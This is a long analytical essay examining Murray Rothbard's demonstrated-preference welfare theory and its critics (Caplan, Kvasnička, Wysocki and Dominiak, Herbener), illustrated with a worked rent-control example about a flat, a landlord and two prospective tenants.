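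Like Mises, Rothbard distinguished consistency from constancy. A consistent person who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, while a constant person keeps the same ranking over time. Inconsistency might be irrational, but changing one's mind is not. If someone picks A over B on Monday and B over C on Tuesday, an economist who assumes constancy infers that she prefers A to C, even though she never faced that choice. Rothbard would not allow the inference, because her tastes may have changed overnight.

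Past choices can still be a guide to future ones even though people's tastes change. Caplan lists some regularities that have survived every invention, such as that most people will eat rather than starve, and that most would pay a lot to escape from an uninhabited island. In his reply to Caplan, *Why Austrian Economics Is More Reality-Based than the Neoclassical Approach* (Mises Wire, 1999), the economist Jörg Guido Hülsmann argues that human action contains no constants, because new ideas keep changing what people do. But people who get a new idea about what to have for dinner usually still want dinner. If every month for a year a tenant has turned down $200 a month to leave, she will probably turn it down next month too.

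### Questionnaires, indifference and goods that nobody bought

Robbins described two ways of finding out what A prefers, asking him or offering him the choice. Rothbard accepted only the second. People who answer a questionnaire about imaginary bundles of goods don't have to live with their answers. They may value things differently when talking than when choosing, and they may lie. Rothbard acknowledged that Samuelson rejected questionnaires too.

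Rothbard also excluded indifference, which means ranking two options equally. He argued that no action can show it, because acting means taking one thing and leaving another. Defenders of indifference often cited Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Rothbard pointed out that starving is a third option, and worse than eating either bale. A sensible donkey would let something like a coin toss decide, and he held that the toss would then have given it a preference.

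This last step is unconvincing. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two bales would have been just as content with the other one, so the toss looks like good evidence of indifference. Caplan says he is often indifferent between colours of clothes. When he picks a green sweater over a blue one, he knows whether he preferred it, even though an observer can't tell from his choice.

Walter Block, another follower of Rothbard, replied to Caplan in *Austrian Theorizing* (1999). According to Caplan, Block granted that a person can be indifferent between two sweaters in the ordinary sense of the word, but argued that economists may give "indifferent" a technical meaning, as physicists do with "work". Block also asked why anybody would act with nothing to gain. Caplan answers that a man can be indifferent between two sweaters and still prefer either one to being cold.

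Hülsmann defends the rule better by arguing that indifference cannot explain why someone took the green sweater. This is true, but welfare economists use indifference for a different purpose. A Pareto improvement must leave nobody worse off, so economists need a way to conclude that a change leaves a bystander exactly as well off as before. If no action can show indifference, they can never conclude this from people's choices.

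*Two Notes on Preference and Indifference* reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that Austrian economists themselves need indifference to explain what makes two things units of the same commodity. One pound of butter is interchangeable with another only if the buyer doesn't care which he gets. Hülsmann responds with a passage from Mises, who held that each portion has its own place in a person's ranking but that equal portions can swap places at will. It is hard to see how they could do so unless the person was indifferent between them.

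Without indifference, economists also lose the usual method of measuring how strongly people prefer things, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based on gambles. Suppose Ben ranks three flats A, B and C in that order, and A scores 1 and C scores 0. If he is indifferent between having B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, B scores ½. If he would rather have B for certain, it scores more than ½, and his preference for B over C counts as stronger than his preference for A over B.

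Rothbard objected that finding the exact score requires a person to be indifferent at some point and to keep the same tastes over a series of choices. He also accepted numerical probabilities for lottery tickets but denied that they apply to unique events, such as the success of a particular business. If he was right, an economist making the case for insuring tenants against rent increases could not conclude that Ben would gain from a fixed rent of $1,325 unless somebody offered him that lease and he took it.

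Rothbard's rule also leaves out people's wishes for public goods that nobody has bought, such as the flood wall. The American economist William Baumol had argued that people may want the government to tax them for such things. Each person would most like everyone else to pay, but would rather be taxed along with the others than go without. Rothbard replied that if everyone preferred paying to going without, they would pay without the government forcing them. He added that a single person's objection would disprove the claim that everybody wanted the compulsion.

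But a choice shows only how a person ranked the alternatives he had. Each neighbour can decide only whether he himself pays or waits for the others, not whether everybody pays or nobody does, so his waiting doesn't show which of those two outcomes he prefers. If we apply Rothbard's principle consistently, it leaves open whether the neighbours want the wall.

### A deal the law forbids

According to the figures in the example, all three people prefer the buyout to the rent ceiling, but the law forbids the buyout, so nobody has chosen it. Ana has shown only that she would rather live in the flat for $800 than do anything else the law allows with the money. The landlord has shown that he would rather have $800 than leave the flat empty, and Ben has shown no preference about the flat.

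An economist who follows Rothbard's rule therefore can't use the buyout to conclude that the ceiling is inefficient. She also can't conclude that it is efficient, because efficiency means no feasible alternative is a Pareto improvement, and that is also a claim about choices people haven't made.

People who broke the law would provide the missing evidence. If Ana secretly let Ben move in for $400 a month while the landlord took $900 in cash, all three would have shown that they preferred the deal, even at the risk of punishment. Under the rule, an economist could learn about the buyout only from people who broke the law.

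Rothbard did not strictly follow this rule himself. He concludes that when a government prohibits A and B from making an exchange "they are willing to make", both lose. But if A and B obeyed, they never demonstrated that they were willing. Perhaps they had begun to negotiate before the ban, but many people never start negotiating a deal they know is illegal.

James Buchanan's approach, in which people test an economist's claim by accepting or refusing the deal, avoids this difficulty. Actual agreement matters as much as Rothbard wanted it to, but the economist can also say beforehand what she expects to happen and why.

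### Preferences that nobody acts on

Caplan gives the example of wanting ice cream right now. Finding someone selling it would take time, so buying it would only show that he wanted ice cream ten minutes later. No action can reveal his present wish, but he knows he has it.

He argues that Rothbard is badly placed to dismiss this kind of knowledge, because Rothbard and Mises both rejected behaviourism, the view that science should study only outward behaviour. Mises used to tell his students that a behaviourist at Grand Central Station would see people rushing back and forth at certain times of day and learn nothing more. Someone who understood that people act for a purpose would realise they were going to work or going home. If the commuters' unseen purposes are real, Caplan's wish for ice cream is presumably real too.

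Hülsmann replies that this wish doesn't explain anything Caplan does. An economist has to explain why Caplan sits in his office thinking about ice cream, and he does so because he prefers it to his other options. This may be a good way to explain behaviour, but it doesn't help much in judging a policy. If a rule stops Ana from taking a deal she wants, the question is whether she is worse off for it, not why she spends her evenings as she does.

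Caplan also points out that Rothbard dismissed an envious man's complaints just because the man could be joking or lying. By the same reasoning, Rothbard would have to dismiss a signed contract, since the two people who signed it might want what it provides, but they might also have been joking or practising their handwriting.

Hülsmann accepts that people's purposes can be hard to identify, but insists that any conclusion about their preferences has to start from something they did. According to Caplan, Block thought signing a contract was different from supposed envy because we know what signing means but don't really know what the envy means. Caplan replies that both take interpretation, and that one is merely harder to interpret than the other.

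He seems to be right. Ben's signature on a lease is strong evidence that he wants the flat, because signing as a joke would cost him $1,500 a month. A complaint about someone else's lease is weaker evidence, because complaining is free. Rothbard had good reason to trust actions more than words, but they differ as evidence only in degree.

Fegley and Israel defend a more modest version of the rule. They accept that other people's actions affect our welfare in ways we never show, but hold that economists cannot scientifically assess these effects. They quote a later essay in which Rothbard granted that historians may know, by interpreting the "hearts and minds of envious neighbors", that these neighbors lose utility. Economists had to leave this loss out because they were confined to demonstrated preference. On this reading, Rothbard's rule limits what economists may claim and is compatible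 with Caplan wanting ice cream.

The modest version is easier to defend, but it supports weaker conclusions. A policymaker has no reason to ignore a fact just because a historian discovered it. And if a historian can know that a trade makes a neighbour worse off, an economist should conclude only that the trade benefits the people who made it, not that it leaves nobody worse off.

Caplan traces the disagreement to the idea that anything less than certainty is ignorance. When a man says he envies the rich, nobody can prove that he means it, but we can still ask how likely it is. Block partly agreed in *Realism* (2003), granting that some claims based on observation are highly probable, such as the claim that elephants are very heavy. Claims based on pure reasoning can be less probable, since a long proof leaves more room for mistakes. Caplan (2003), in *Probability and the Synthetic A Priori*,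 replies that Block can then no longer call claims about people's minds unscientific just because they are uncertain, since physics and chemistry also depend on observation and nobody calls them unscientific.

Caplan recommends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

new probability = h·p / [h·p + f·(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of a claim before the evidence comes in, h is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and f is how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose it seems 60% likely that Ana would leave for $400 a month. She then says in a survey that she would. If 90% of the tenants who would really leave say so, and 20% of those who wouldn't also say so, the probability rises to

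(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.54/0.62 ≈ 87%.

Now suppose the government promises to pay tenants whatever they claim to need. Almost all of them will say that $400 is too little, whether or not that's true. If both kinds of tenant are equally likely to say this, the formula leaves the probability at 60%. Rothbard's suspicion of questionnaires is justified here, but only because these tenants have a reason to mislead, so it doesn't justify ignoring every answer.

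The obvious source for the figures of 90% and 20% is what other tenants did when they received real offers, like those landlords make in San Francisco. Applying the figures to Ana assumes that she resembles those tenants and that people's tastes are fairly stable, which Rothbard would not accept. Choices therefore remain the best evidence, but economists can use some people's choices to estimate what others would choose, without comparing Ana's gain with anyone else's loss.

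### Better off than what?

Even after someone makes a choice, it may be unclear whether it left him better off. Wysocki and Dominiak (2023), in *How Does Justice Relate to Economic Welfare?*, describe a blackmailer who demands $1 million from a victim and threatens to gossip about his secrets if he refuses. The victim pays. Suppose exposure would have been as bad for him as losing $1.5 million. Paying leaves him $500,000 better off than refusing would have, but $1 million worse off than if the blackmailer had never appeared. Wysocki and Dominiak would say he benefits relatively but not absolutely.

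They compare the blackmailer with a car dealer and with a highwayman who demands the victim's money or his life.

| Who receives the money | Payer's position compared with refusing | Payer's position compared with never meeting that person |
|---|---|---|
| Car dealer | Better | Better |
| Highwayman | Better | Worse |
| Blackmailer | Better | Worse |

Rothbard thought blackmail should be legal because it involves no violence or threat of violence. According to Wysocki and Dominiak, his followers therefore face a dilemma. If people benefit from an exchange whenever they end up better off than if they had refused, then a highwayman's victim benefits from being robbed. If they must also end up better off than if they had never met the other party, then blackmail, which Rothbard considered a legitimate exchange, leaves its victim worse off.

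Fegley and Israel reply that a world without the blackmailer is the wrong baseline. They imagine a woman who buys an apple for $1 but would rather have bought a banana, which nobody was selling at that price. The purchase still benefits her, because the banana was never an option. In their view, the right baseline is what would happen if nobody violated anyone's rights. The blackmailer has a right to gossip, so the baseline is exposure, and the victim gains by paying to avoid it. The highwayman has no right to kill, so the baseline is that the victim keeps both her life and her money, and she loses by paying.

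This separates the two cases without relying on the victims' preferences, since both victims showed that they would rather pay than suffer what the other person threatened. Fegley and Israel acknowledge that welfare economics needs a theory of property rights before it can start. They add that when Rothbard claimed in 1956 to reach his conclusions without any ethical judgement, he was taking the ethics of free exchange for granted. This is a large concession, because someone who believes in a right to privacy would put the blackmailer in the same category as the highwayman, and the victim's choice could not show that this was a mistake.

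The same problem arises with rent control. Suppose the law lets the landlord and Ana waive the ceiling, and he pays her $300 a month to leave and then rents to Ben for $1,500. His surplus is $900 − $300 = $600, which is $400 more than under the ceiling but $300 less than if there had never been one. He signs the same agreement whether or not Ana has a genuine right to stay. If she does, she has sold him something, as the car dealer did, but if the ceiling violates his property rights, he has paid for something that was already his.

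### Envy and the Pareto test

Under what Rothbard called the unanimity rule, we can say that social utility has risen only if a change meets the Pareto criterion. By social utility he meant the welfare of everyone concerned, which he did not treat as a sum. Envy was a problem for this rule because if a neighbour feels worse whenever Ben gets a nice flat, even a voluntary lease may leave the neighbour worse off. Rothbard answered that nothing the neighbour does reveals his feelings about other people's exchanges. In *The Argument from Envy*, a section of his book *Power and Market*, Rothbard called such envy "pure moonshine" from the standpoint of praxeology.

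Caplan replies that, by the same reasoning, nobody can prove that outsiders don't mind a trade either. Rothbard treats a loss that nobody has demonstrated as if it didn't exist. Ben's lease shows that he and the landlord each expect to gain, but it isn't evidence that nobody else loses, which a Pareto improvement also requires.

Fegley and Israel's own reasoning about another case makes this harder to accept. Wysocki and Dominiak imagine a man who is delighted to see a thief carry off a broken fridge he wanted to get rid of, and who decides not to interfere. Fegley and Israel respond that his inaction doesn't show he wanted the fridge gone, because he might have been afraid of the thief or unwilling to get up. By the same reasoning, a neighbour who doesn't interfere with Ben's lease hasn't shown that he doesn't mind it. Choices can therefore show that the people who trade expect to gain,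 but not that their trade is a Pareto improvement.

The ordinary Pareto test allows preferences that nobody has acted on, so it has to deal with envy directly. Consider again the two people who divide $100, but suppose each one's utility is his own money minus a fraction a of the other's:

u₁ = m₁ − a·m₂ and u₂ = m₂ − a·m₁.

Let a be ½. When each person has $40, each has a utility of 20. Moving to (50, 50) raises both utilities to 25, so it is a Pareto improvement. Moving to (45, 55) lowers the first person's utility to 45 − 27.5 = 17.5, even though he has $5 more. When both people gain money, the change is a Pareto improvement only if neither gains more than twice as much as the other.

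If a is 1, each person cares only about how far ahead of the other he is. Any change that helps one then hurts the other, so no change is a Pareto improvement. Every division of the $100 is Pareto efficient, and so is throwing all of it away.

Milder envy can also matter if enough people feel it. The buyout leaves $600 a month for Ana, Ben and the landlord to share. If one neighbour resented seeing Ana paid to leave but would accept it for $50 a month, they could pay him and still have $550 to share, so the ceiling would remain inefficient. If a thousand people each wanted $1 a month, the $600 would not cover them. The ceiling would then be efficient, unless some other change could satisfy everyone, because of slight resentment among people who might never have seen the flat. Paying people for their resentment would also lead some to pretend to feel it.

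Goodwill has the opposite effect. If a friend of Ana's would pay $50 a month to see her better off, the buyout would have $650 to share. Envy can also count against rent control, because some people may resent Ana's cheap flat.

The housing example avoids all this by assuming that each person cares only about their own surplus. An economist can make the same assumption about a whole city, and the Pareto test will then be much easier to pass. But this means deciding which preferences should count, and people's rankings cannot settle that. A man may dislike his neighbour's chimney smoke and also envy his neighbour's better flat, and by his own ranking both make him worse off. Counting the smoke but not the envy requires a further reason, such as a belief that people have a right to clean air but no right to be ahead of their neighbours.

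## Whether Rothbard's theory leaves the effects of intervention indeterminate

Rothbard drew two conclusions from demonstrated preference and the unanimity rule. The first is that a free market always raises social utility, and the second is that government action never does. He thought economists could establish both claims without making any ethical judgement. But he also wrote that economists can say nothing about social utility when a government interferes with an exchange. If so, it is hard to see how they could know that such interference never increases it.

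### From one lease to the whole market

When Ben rents the flat for $1,500, he and the landlord both show that they expect to gain, and nobody else does anything that shows a loss. Rothbard concludes that social utility has risen. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he defines the free market as the array of all voluntary exchanges. He reasons that if each exchange raises social utility, the market as a whole must too.

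This argument works only if exchanges don't harm outsiders, and the traders' own choices can't show whether they do. Rothbard dismisses envy and also answers objections about pollution, falling incomes and rising prices.

Rothbard treats pollution as an invasion of property and defines a free market as one without such invasions, so smoke from a steel mill doesn't count against it. The economist Michal Kvasnička (2008) objects in *Rothbard's Welfare Theory* that defining and enforcing property rights costs money, so no real market has complete ones. Either a free market can't exist, or Rothbard's conclusion doesn't apply to real markets. Replying in *In Defense of Rothbardian Welfare Economics*, Jeffrey Herbener (2008) blames pollution on governments that fail to enforce property rights, and argues that pollution therefore can't justify more intervention. That may be a good reason to enforce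 the rights, but a launderer whose sheets turn grey from the smoke has still lost something, whoever is to blame.

Rothbard argues that nobody distributes incomes in a free market. People get their money by selling things to each other, and in his view, since every sale benefits both sides, the resulting incomes must also raise social utility. But a sale can lower somebody else's income. Suppose Ben accepts a second landlord's offer of a similar flat for $1,200. The first landlord can now get at most $1,000, from Ana, so he loses at least $500 a month. Kvasnička points out that under the unanimity rule it doesn't matter why a person loses.

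In *"Social Utility" and Government Transfers of Wealth*, David Osterfeld defends the Austrian view with the case of two men competing for a job. One offers to work for $4.75 an hour, and the other gets the job by offering $4.50. Osterfeld argues that the disappointed man has lost only a hope and is no worse off than before he made his offer, because he didn't have the job then either. This seems right about the disappointed man, but the first landlord did have Ben's $1,500.

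Rothbard's remaining answer is that nobody can compare people's utilities at different times. He applies it to cartels. If producers agree to raise their prices, he holds that the market maximised social utility before the agreement and maximises it again afterwards, because in both periods people make only the exchanges they choose. (By "maximises" he doesn't mean that it produces the largest sum.)

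This answer makes the first conclusion much narrower than it sounds. Each exchange leaves its participants better off than they would be without it, given what everyone else has already done. It doesn't follow that people are better off this year than last year, or better off with a cartel than without one.

### Prohibitions and taxes

According to Rothbard, only the state can legally interfere with other people's exchanges by violence or get its income by compulsion. Criminals do both illegally, and he analyses them the same way.

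Rothbard says that when a government forbids an exchange two people want to make, both of them lose. The officials who forbid it must expect to gain, or they wouldn't have done it. If the government instead forces two people to trade, the officials again gain and at least one of the two loses, because otherwise no force would be necessary.

The $800 ceiling forbids Ben's lease, costing the landlord $700 a month and Ben $100. The officials who imposed it showed that they wanted to, perhaps because they hoped to win votes. Ana gains too, though no action of hers demonstrates it. Rothbard's argument doesn't depend on her gain, because the officials would have demonstrated theirs even if the law had helped no tenant.

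Many government acts don't forbid or force any particular exchange, so Rothbard adds an argument about taxes. If everyone would voluntarily pay as much as they pay in tax, governments wouldn't need to compel them. Governments do compel them, so some people must be paying more than they would choose to, and those people lose. Since every government act depends on taxes, every one involves a loss to somebody, and none can raise social utility.

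Steps 1 and 2 are plausible for any real tax, but step 3 is a problem. Each of the three neighbours by the river would rather let the others buy the flood wall, yet the tax and the wall together leave all of them better off. Rothbard would answer that they have never demonstrated this gain. If so, an economist who follows him can't count the gain, but she can't assume it is zero either.

Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the $900 is already in the treasury, and officials are deciding whether to build the wall or leave the money there. Building it could benefit all three neighbours and harm nobody. The neighbours have paid the tax in either case, so that loss doesn't count against building. Rothbard can still object to taxing and building together, but his claim about "no act of government whatever" also covers the decision to build.

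Fegley and Israel defend the second conclusion, but they think Rothbard should have written "state" rather than "government", because one can imagine a government to which everyone consents. If all citizens paid willingly, the argument from taxation would not apply to them. Fegley and Israel add that nobody could know whether they did until the compulsion ended.

### Saying nothing and saying never

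Rothbard writes of the forbidden exchange that "we can therefore say nothing about social utility in this case". A few lines later he concludes that "no government interference with exchanges can ever increase social utility", and then extends this to every act of government. He introduces the conclusion with "therefore", as if it followed from the earlier statement.

In 1993 the economist David Prychitko called Rothbard's position "a careless self-contradiction". His complaint, quoted in Wysocki and Dominiak's *Social welfare, interventionism, and indeterminacy* (2024), was that Rothbard had jumped from agnosticism to certainty. An economist who can't say how a price ceiling affects social utility can't rule out either a rise or a fall.

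Caplan argues that Rothbard's theory leaves the effect of every intervention indeterminate, and so supports the free market much less than people usually assume. On this reading, the theory prevents other economists from defending an intervention as efficient, but it also prevents Rothbard from calling any intervention inefficient.

Kvasnička agrees that the effect is "only indeterminate", but he thinks the theory's deeper fault is that Rothbard uses a different rule about which losses count for each of his two conclusions.

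| Which losses count | Ben's lease, if a neighbour envies him | The rent ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only losses that people demonstrate | Social utility rises | Social utility rises |
| All losses | No verdict | No verdict |

The top right entry is surprising. The officials demonstrate a gain by imposing the ceiling, but the landlord and Ben only obey, which doesn't demonstrate a loss any more than the envious neighbour's silence does. Kvasnička remarks that even a murder would raise social utility on these terms. Rothbard has to judge the lease by the top row and the ceiling by the bottom row to reach his own conclusions.

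Kvasnička argues that Rothbard is also inconsistent about cartels. Rothbard ignores customers' loss when a cartel raises prices, because they can't demonstrate it. But he says a government ban on the cartel "demonstrably injures" the producers, who can't demonstrate their loss either.

Herbener replies that economists can deduce a loss from the use of force. The landlord owns the flat, and the government threatens to punish him if he lets it for $1,500. He must therefore choose something he likes less than what he could have had without the interference. Herbener admits that an economist could not learn this just by watching the landlord, because a forced transfer can look the same as a voluntary one. The economist also has to know who owns what and who is making threats. A cartel's customers face no threats, and by buying at the higher price they show that they still prefer the goods to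 the money.

But ownership and a threat aren't enough to establish a loss. Suppose the ceiling were $2,000 instead of $800. The landlord would own the same flat and face the same penalty, but he would lose nothing, because even Ben won't pay more than $1,600. To conclude that the $800 ceiling hurts him, an economist must also know that he would otherwise have charged more, which is a hypothetical preference. This is a very safe guess, particularly if he was charging $1,500 until the law changed, but if economists may make it, they need a reason not to make similar guesses about an envious neighbour or a cartel's customers.

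Kvasnička finds another problem in Rothbard's own monetary theory, according to which increasing the money supply brings society no benefit. Suppose the supply grows by 1%, and prices rise so that everyone's savings buy slightly less. If the new money is gold from private mines, Rothbard's first conclusion implies that social utility has risen, because the miners sold it voluntarily. If the government printed the money, his second conclusion implies that social utility hasn't risen, even though savers lose the same amount either way. William Barnett and Walter Block accepted this result and used it to criticise the monetary theory. Kvasnička thinks it counts against the welfare theory instead.

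### Wysocki and Dominiak's defence

Wysocki and Dominiak, who had earlier criticised Rothbard's treatment of blackmail, side with him on this question. They argue that his critics confuse two claims. Under strong indeterminacy, economists can't say whether an intervention raises social utility, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Under weak indeterminacy, they know that intervention never raises social utility, but can't say whether it lowers social utility or leaves it unchanged.

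The weak version, that intervention never raises social utility, would still be a serious criticism of government, because an institution that can never make society better off and may make it worse off is redundant at best. This version would also remove the contradiction, since "we can say nothing" would mean only that economists can't tell whether social utility fell or stayed the same, which is compatible with knowing that it didn't rise.

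Their main argument that Rothbard meant the weak version starts from his wording of the unanimity rule, and has three steps:

1. Economists can say that social utility rose only if nobody lost.
2. So if somebody lost, they cannot say that it rose.
3. So if somebody lost, it did not rise.

Step 2 follows from step 1 by contraposition, the rule that "A only if B" implies "if not B, then not A", but step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Suppose a doctor may diagnose an infection only after a positive test. If the test is negative, or she never does one, she can't say that the patient is infected, but the patient may still be infected.

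Wysocki and Dominiak acknowledge that their reading is disputable. When he states the rule, Rothbard writes that a single loser prevents economics from "saying anything about social utility", which fits strong indeterminacy better. They discuss this sentence in a footnote and give several reasons for preferring their own reading. They argue that Rothbard's second conclusion would be "disappointingly uninformative" if economists couldn't say anything about the effects of intervention. It would also be odd for him to stress that government can't raise social utility if he knew just as little about whether government lowers it.

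Rothbard's purpose may explain this. Herbener describes his welfare theory as a criticism of mainstream economists who used Pareto's standard to justify state intervention. Someone arguing with those economists would naturally stress that they can't show intervention raises welfare, even if he couldn't show that it lowers welfare either.

Wysocki and Dominiak also argue that the weak version fits better with Rothbard's fierce opposition to the state. But that opposition rested mainly on natural rights. Herbener quotes a recorded lecture in which Rothbard complained that people thought social utility was his whole case for laissez-faire. He called the argument "really a gimmick" to show economists who accept Pareto's standard what follows from it. Rothbard also ends his 1956 essay by saying that its results imply no plea for laissez-faire and might even help someone who admires coercion. A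 person can consistently oppose the state strongly on moral grounds and weakly on economic ones.

Their last reason is charity, since a reader should avoid accusing an author of contradicting himself on a single page if another reading is available. That is good practice, but the weak reading turns out to contain a contradiction as well. Step 3 applies to any change that hurts somebody, so apply it to the housing example. Suppose the law allows the buyout, in which Ben pays the landlord $900 and Ana $400, and nobody else minds. Let W stand for the level of social utility. Then

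W(no control) ≤ W(ceiling) < W(buyout) ≤ W(no control).

The first inequality holds because moving from the ceiling to no control hurts Ana, so by step 3 social utility doesn't rise. The second holds because moving from the ceiling to the buyout benefits all three people, so social utility rises. The third holds because moving from no control to the buyout costs the landlord $600 a month, so social utility doesn't rise. Together they imply that social utility with no control is lower than itself.

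A defender could restrict step 3 to government interventions, but would need a justification other than Rothbard's unanimity rule, which covers every change. The defender could instead deny that social utility has levels to compare. But then an intervention can't lower social utility or leave it unchanged, so weak indeterminacy disappears too.

### Four readings of Rothbard's silence

The dispute is partly about what it means for social utility to rise or fall. Rothbard's remarks about intervention can be read in at least four ways.

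| Reading | What happens when some people gain and others lose | Can social utility rise? | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | It may change, but economists can't find out how | Yes | Yes |
| Undefined | It has no level that could change | No | No |
| Weakly indeterminate | It falls or stays the same | No | Yes |
| True by definition | It doesn't count as a rise, because "rise" means that somebody gains and nobody loses | No | Depends on what "fall" means |

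Osterfeld states the "unknown" reading most clearly. He writes that the people who benefit from a government act may gain more than the others lose, or less, and that nobody can find out which with certainty. Fegley and Israel likewise take Rothbard's remark to be about the limits of economics as a science. The contradiction disappears if "no act of government can increase social utility" means that no economist can show that one did. But on that reading, no economist could show that an act had lowered it either, at least when somebody gained.

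The problem with this reading is that it assumes there is a total utility that economists don't know. Rothbard did not treat social utility as a sum, and he denied that a unit of satisfaction exists. If there is no such unit, there is no fact for economists to discover about whether Ana's gain exceeds the landlord's loss.

That points towards the "undefined" reading. Wysocki and Dominiak suggest this reading in a footnote, although they don't defend it. They write that the word "indeterminate" already presupposes that people's utilities can be compared, and that Rothbard's conclusion follows trivially from his view that they can't. Fegley and Israel come close to the same reading when they describe a group's utility as having many dimensions, so that one person's benefit and another's harm may not belong on the same scale even if somebody could measure them. The "undefined" reading suits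 Rothbard's premises well. But if social utility has no level when people's interests conflict, government can't raise it only because there is no level to raise, and can't lower it for the same reason.

The remaining option is to make the second conclusion true by definition. If "social utility rose" just means that somebody gained and nobody lost, then an intervention with a loser can't raise it. This requires no comparison between people, and it avoids the problem with step 3, because a change that doesn't meet the definition of a rise is not a rise. Rothbard's remark that economists can say nothing would then be an exaggeration, because they could at least say that an intervention with a loser doesn't raise social utility.

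Kvasnička uses the matching definition of a fall in social utility, by which it falls when somebody loses and nobody gains. Under the ceiling, Ana and the officials gain, so social utility doesn't fall. No intervention could lower it, since Rothbard holds that the officials behind every intervention expect to gain. Herbener accepts this result. He writes that no case could count as a clear deterioration, because nobody would act to bring one about. With this definition, Rothbard's theory therefore implies that government can neither raise nor lower social utility.

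If social utility is instead defined to fall whenever somebody loses, then imposing the ceiling lowers it, because the landlord and Ben lose, and lifting the ceiling also lowers it, because Ana loses. This definition therefore can't rank having the ceiling against not having it. It also implies that Ben's move to the cheaper flat lowers social utility.

Rewording one of Rothbard's sentences removes the contradiction, but the suggestion that his principles count against intervention in particular can't be saved. The "unknown" and "undefined" readings treat rises and falls in social utility alike, and so does the definitional reading when it includes the matching definition of a fall. Only the weak reading supports Rothbard's side, and it depends on an invalid step.

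### Claims that intervention lowers social utility

Rothbard did not claim that intervention lowers social utility, though some of his followers have. In a 1976 essay, which Wysocki and Dominiak quote, he wrote that "we cannot say that any action of the State decreases social utility".

Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist and philosopher of Rothbard's school, held that every deviation from the free market lowers social utility. This doesn't follow from demonstrated preference and the unanimity rule, because officials gain from intervention, and Hoppe would need a further reason to leave their gain out. A theory of property doesn't provide one. It can condemn gains that people make by violating somebody's rights, such as a highwayman's gain from taking a purse, but it can't show that the highwayman would be happier without the purse.

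Joseph Salerno, another Austrian economist, argued in 1993 for a "more radical conclusion" than Rothbard's. According to the passage Wysocki and Dominiak quote, he thought he could "completely discount any gains" to the people who intervene and those they help. In the housing example, this means giving Ana's dollars a weight of zero, so the total gain from repealing the ceiling is $800 instead of $600.

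Ignoring Ana's $200 is as much an interpersonal comparison as counting it double. Salerno could avoid the comparison only by showing that neither Ana nor the officials gain. That is difficult to show for the officials, because they chose to impose the ceiling and Rothbard's own rule infers people's preferences from their choices.

In 1997 Herbener described involuntary interactions as "Pareto-Inferior". Kvasnička objected that their effect on welfare is indeterminate, and Herbener answered that he had meant only that economists can't conclude that welfare improved, not that it fell. The term is confusing because people use it in several ways. Most economists call one state Pareto inferior to another if moving from the first to the second would be a Pareto improvement. An article on Mises Wire calls a situation Pareto inferior whenever any Pareto improvement is still available. In Herbener's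 sense, imposing the rent ceiling and repealing it are both Pareto inferior, because each hurts somebody.

A more promising way to show that social utility falls is to argue that the people who gain at first lose later. Rothbard suggests in two footnotes that many interventions eventually hurt even the people who imposed them or benefited immediately. Wysocki and Dominiak cite his example of price ceilings that cause shortages even when well intended.

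Suppose the landlord stops doing repairs, and after a few years the flat is worth only $800 a month to Ana. Her surplus is now zero, as it would be without the ceiling. Suppose also that the officials lose the next election over the policy and wish they had never introduced it. If we look only at where everyone has ended up, the landlord and Ben are worse off than they would have been and nobody is better off, so social utility has fallen even by the matching definition.

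This argument needs no weights, but it depends on facts that may differ by policy. Diamond and colleagues' estimates for San Francisco suggest that some tenants keep their gains, and one such tenant is enough to defeat the argument. It also requires comparing how people fare at different times, and how they fare with how they would have fared without the policy. Rothbard would not allow such comparisons in welfare economics, and he placed the long-run argument in what he called general economics.

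Osterfeld agrees that an act which harms somebody and benefits nobody lowers social utility, and thinks such acts are less rare than people might suppose. For other cases he lowers the standard of proof from absolute to reasonable certainty. He compares Robert Baron III, a multimillionaire, with Herb, who is close to starving. An extra dollar might satisfy the millionth item on Robert's list of wants and the fifth on Herb's. Robert could conceivably get more out of it, but Osterfeld thinks anyone who believes so should explain what makes Robert or Herb so unusual.

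He concludes that economists can be reasonably certain about extreme cases, such as a policy that takes money from the very poor and gives it to the very rich. This is a sensible way to argue that some interventions lower welfare, much like Pigou's presumption about people of similar temperament. But it requires dropping the ban on comparing people's utilities, and it also supports moving a dollar from Robert to Herb. Osterfeld does not think massive redistribution would raise social welfare, so he needs another objection to it, such as its effects over time.

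## What an indeterminate verdict costs and what could replace it

An economist who can't say whether an intervention raises or lowers social utility has to give up judgements that most economists make routinely. Some followers of Rothbard accept this limit because they think the case against the state rests on ethics. Other Austrian economists have looked for a different standard for judging intervention.

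### Judgements that economists would lose

Caplan points out that economists who accept Rothbard's theory can't call rent control, piracy or communism inefficient.

Suppose pirates seize a cargo worth $10,000 to a merchant and sell it for $4,000. If the merchant had paid them $6,000 to let the ship pass, he would have been $4,000 better off and they would have been $2,000 better off. The seizure was therefore Pareto inefficient, provided the two sides could have made such a deal and trusted each other to keep it. But this conclusion depends on preferences about a deal that nobody made, so Rothbard's rule excludes it. An economist who follows the rule can say only that the pirates gained and the merchant lost. If some officials preferred running a planned economy to their other options, she can likewise say only that communism benefited some people and harmed others.

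She also can't rank a mild policy against a severe one. Suppose a legislature must choose among rent ceilings of $1,400, $800 and $500. At $1,400 Ben still rents the flat, because Ana would pay at most $1,000. At $500 the landlord leaves it empty, because he won't accept less than $600.

| Monthly surplus | Landlord | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of $1,400: Ben is the tenant | $800 | $0 | $200 |
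| Ceiling of $800: Ana is the tenant | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Ceiling of $500: the flat is empty | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If only these three people matter, raising the ceiling from $500 to either of the other levels is an ordinary Pareto improvement, but the Pareto criterion doesn't rank those two levels against each other. Under Rothbard's rule, even the $500 ceiling can't be ranked against the others. While it is in force, nobody shows that they would let or rent the flat at $800, and the officials who chose $500 have shown that they preferred it. Weak indeterminacy doesn't help, because even if none of the ceilings raises social utility, any of them might lower it the most.

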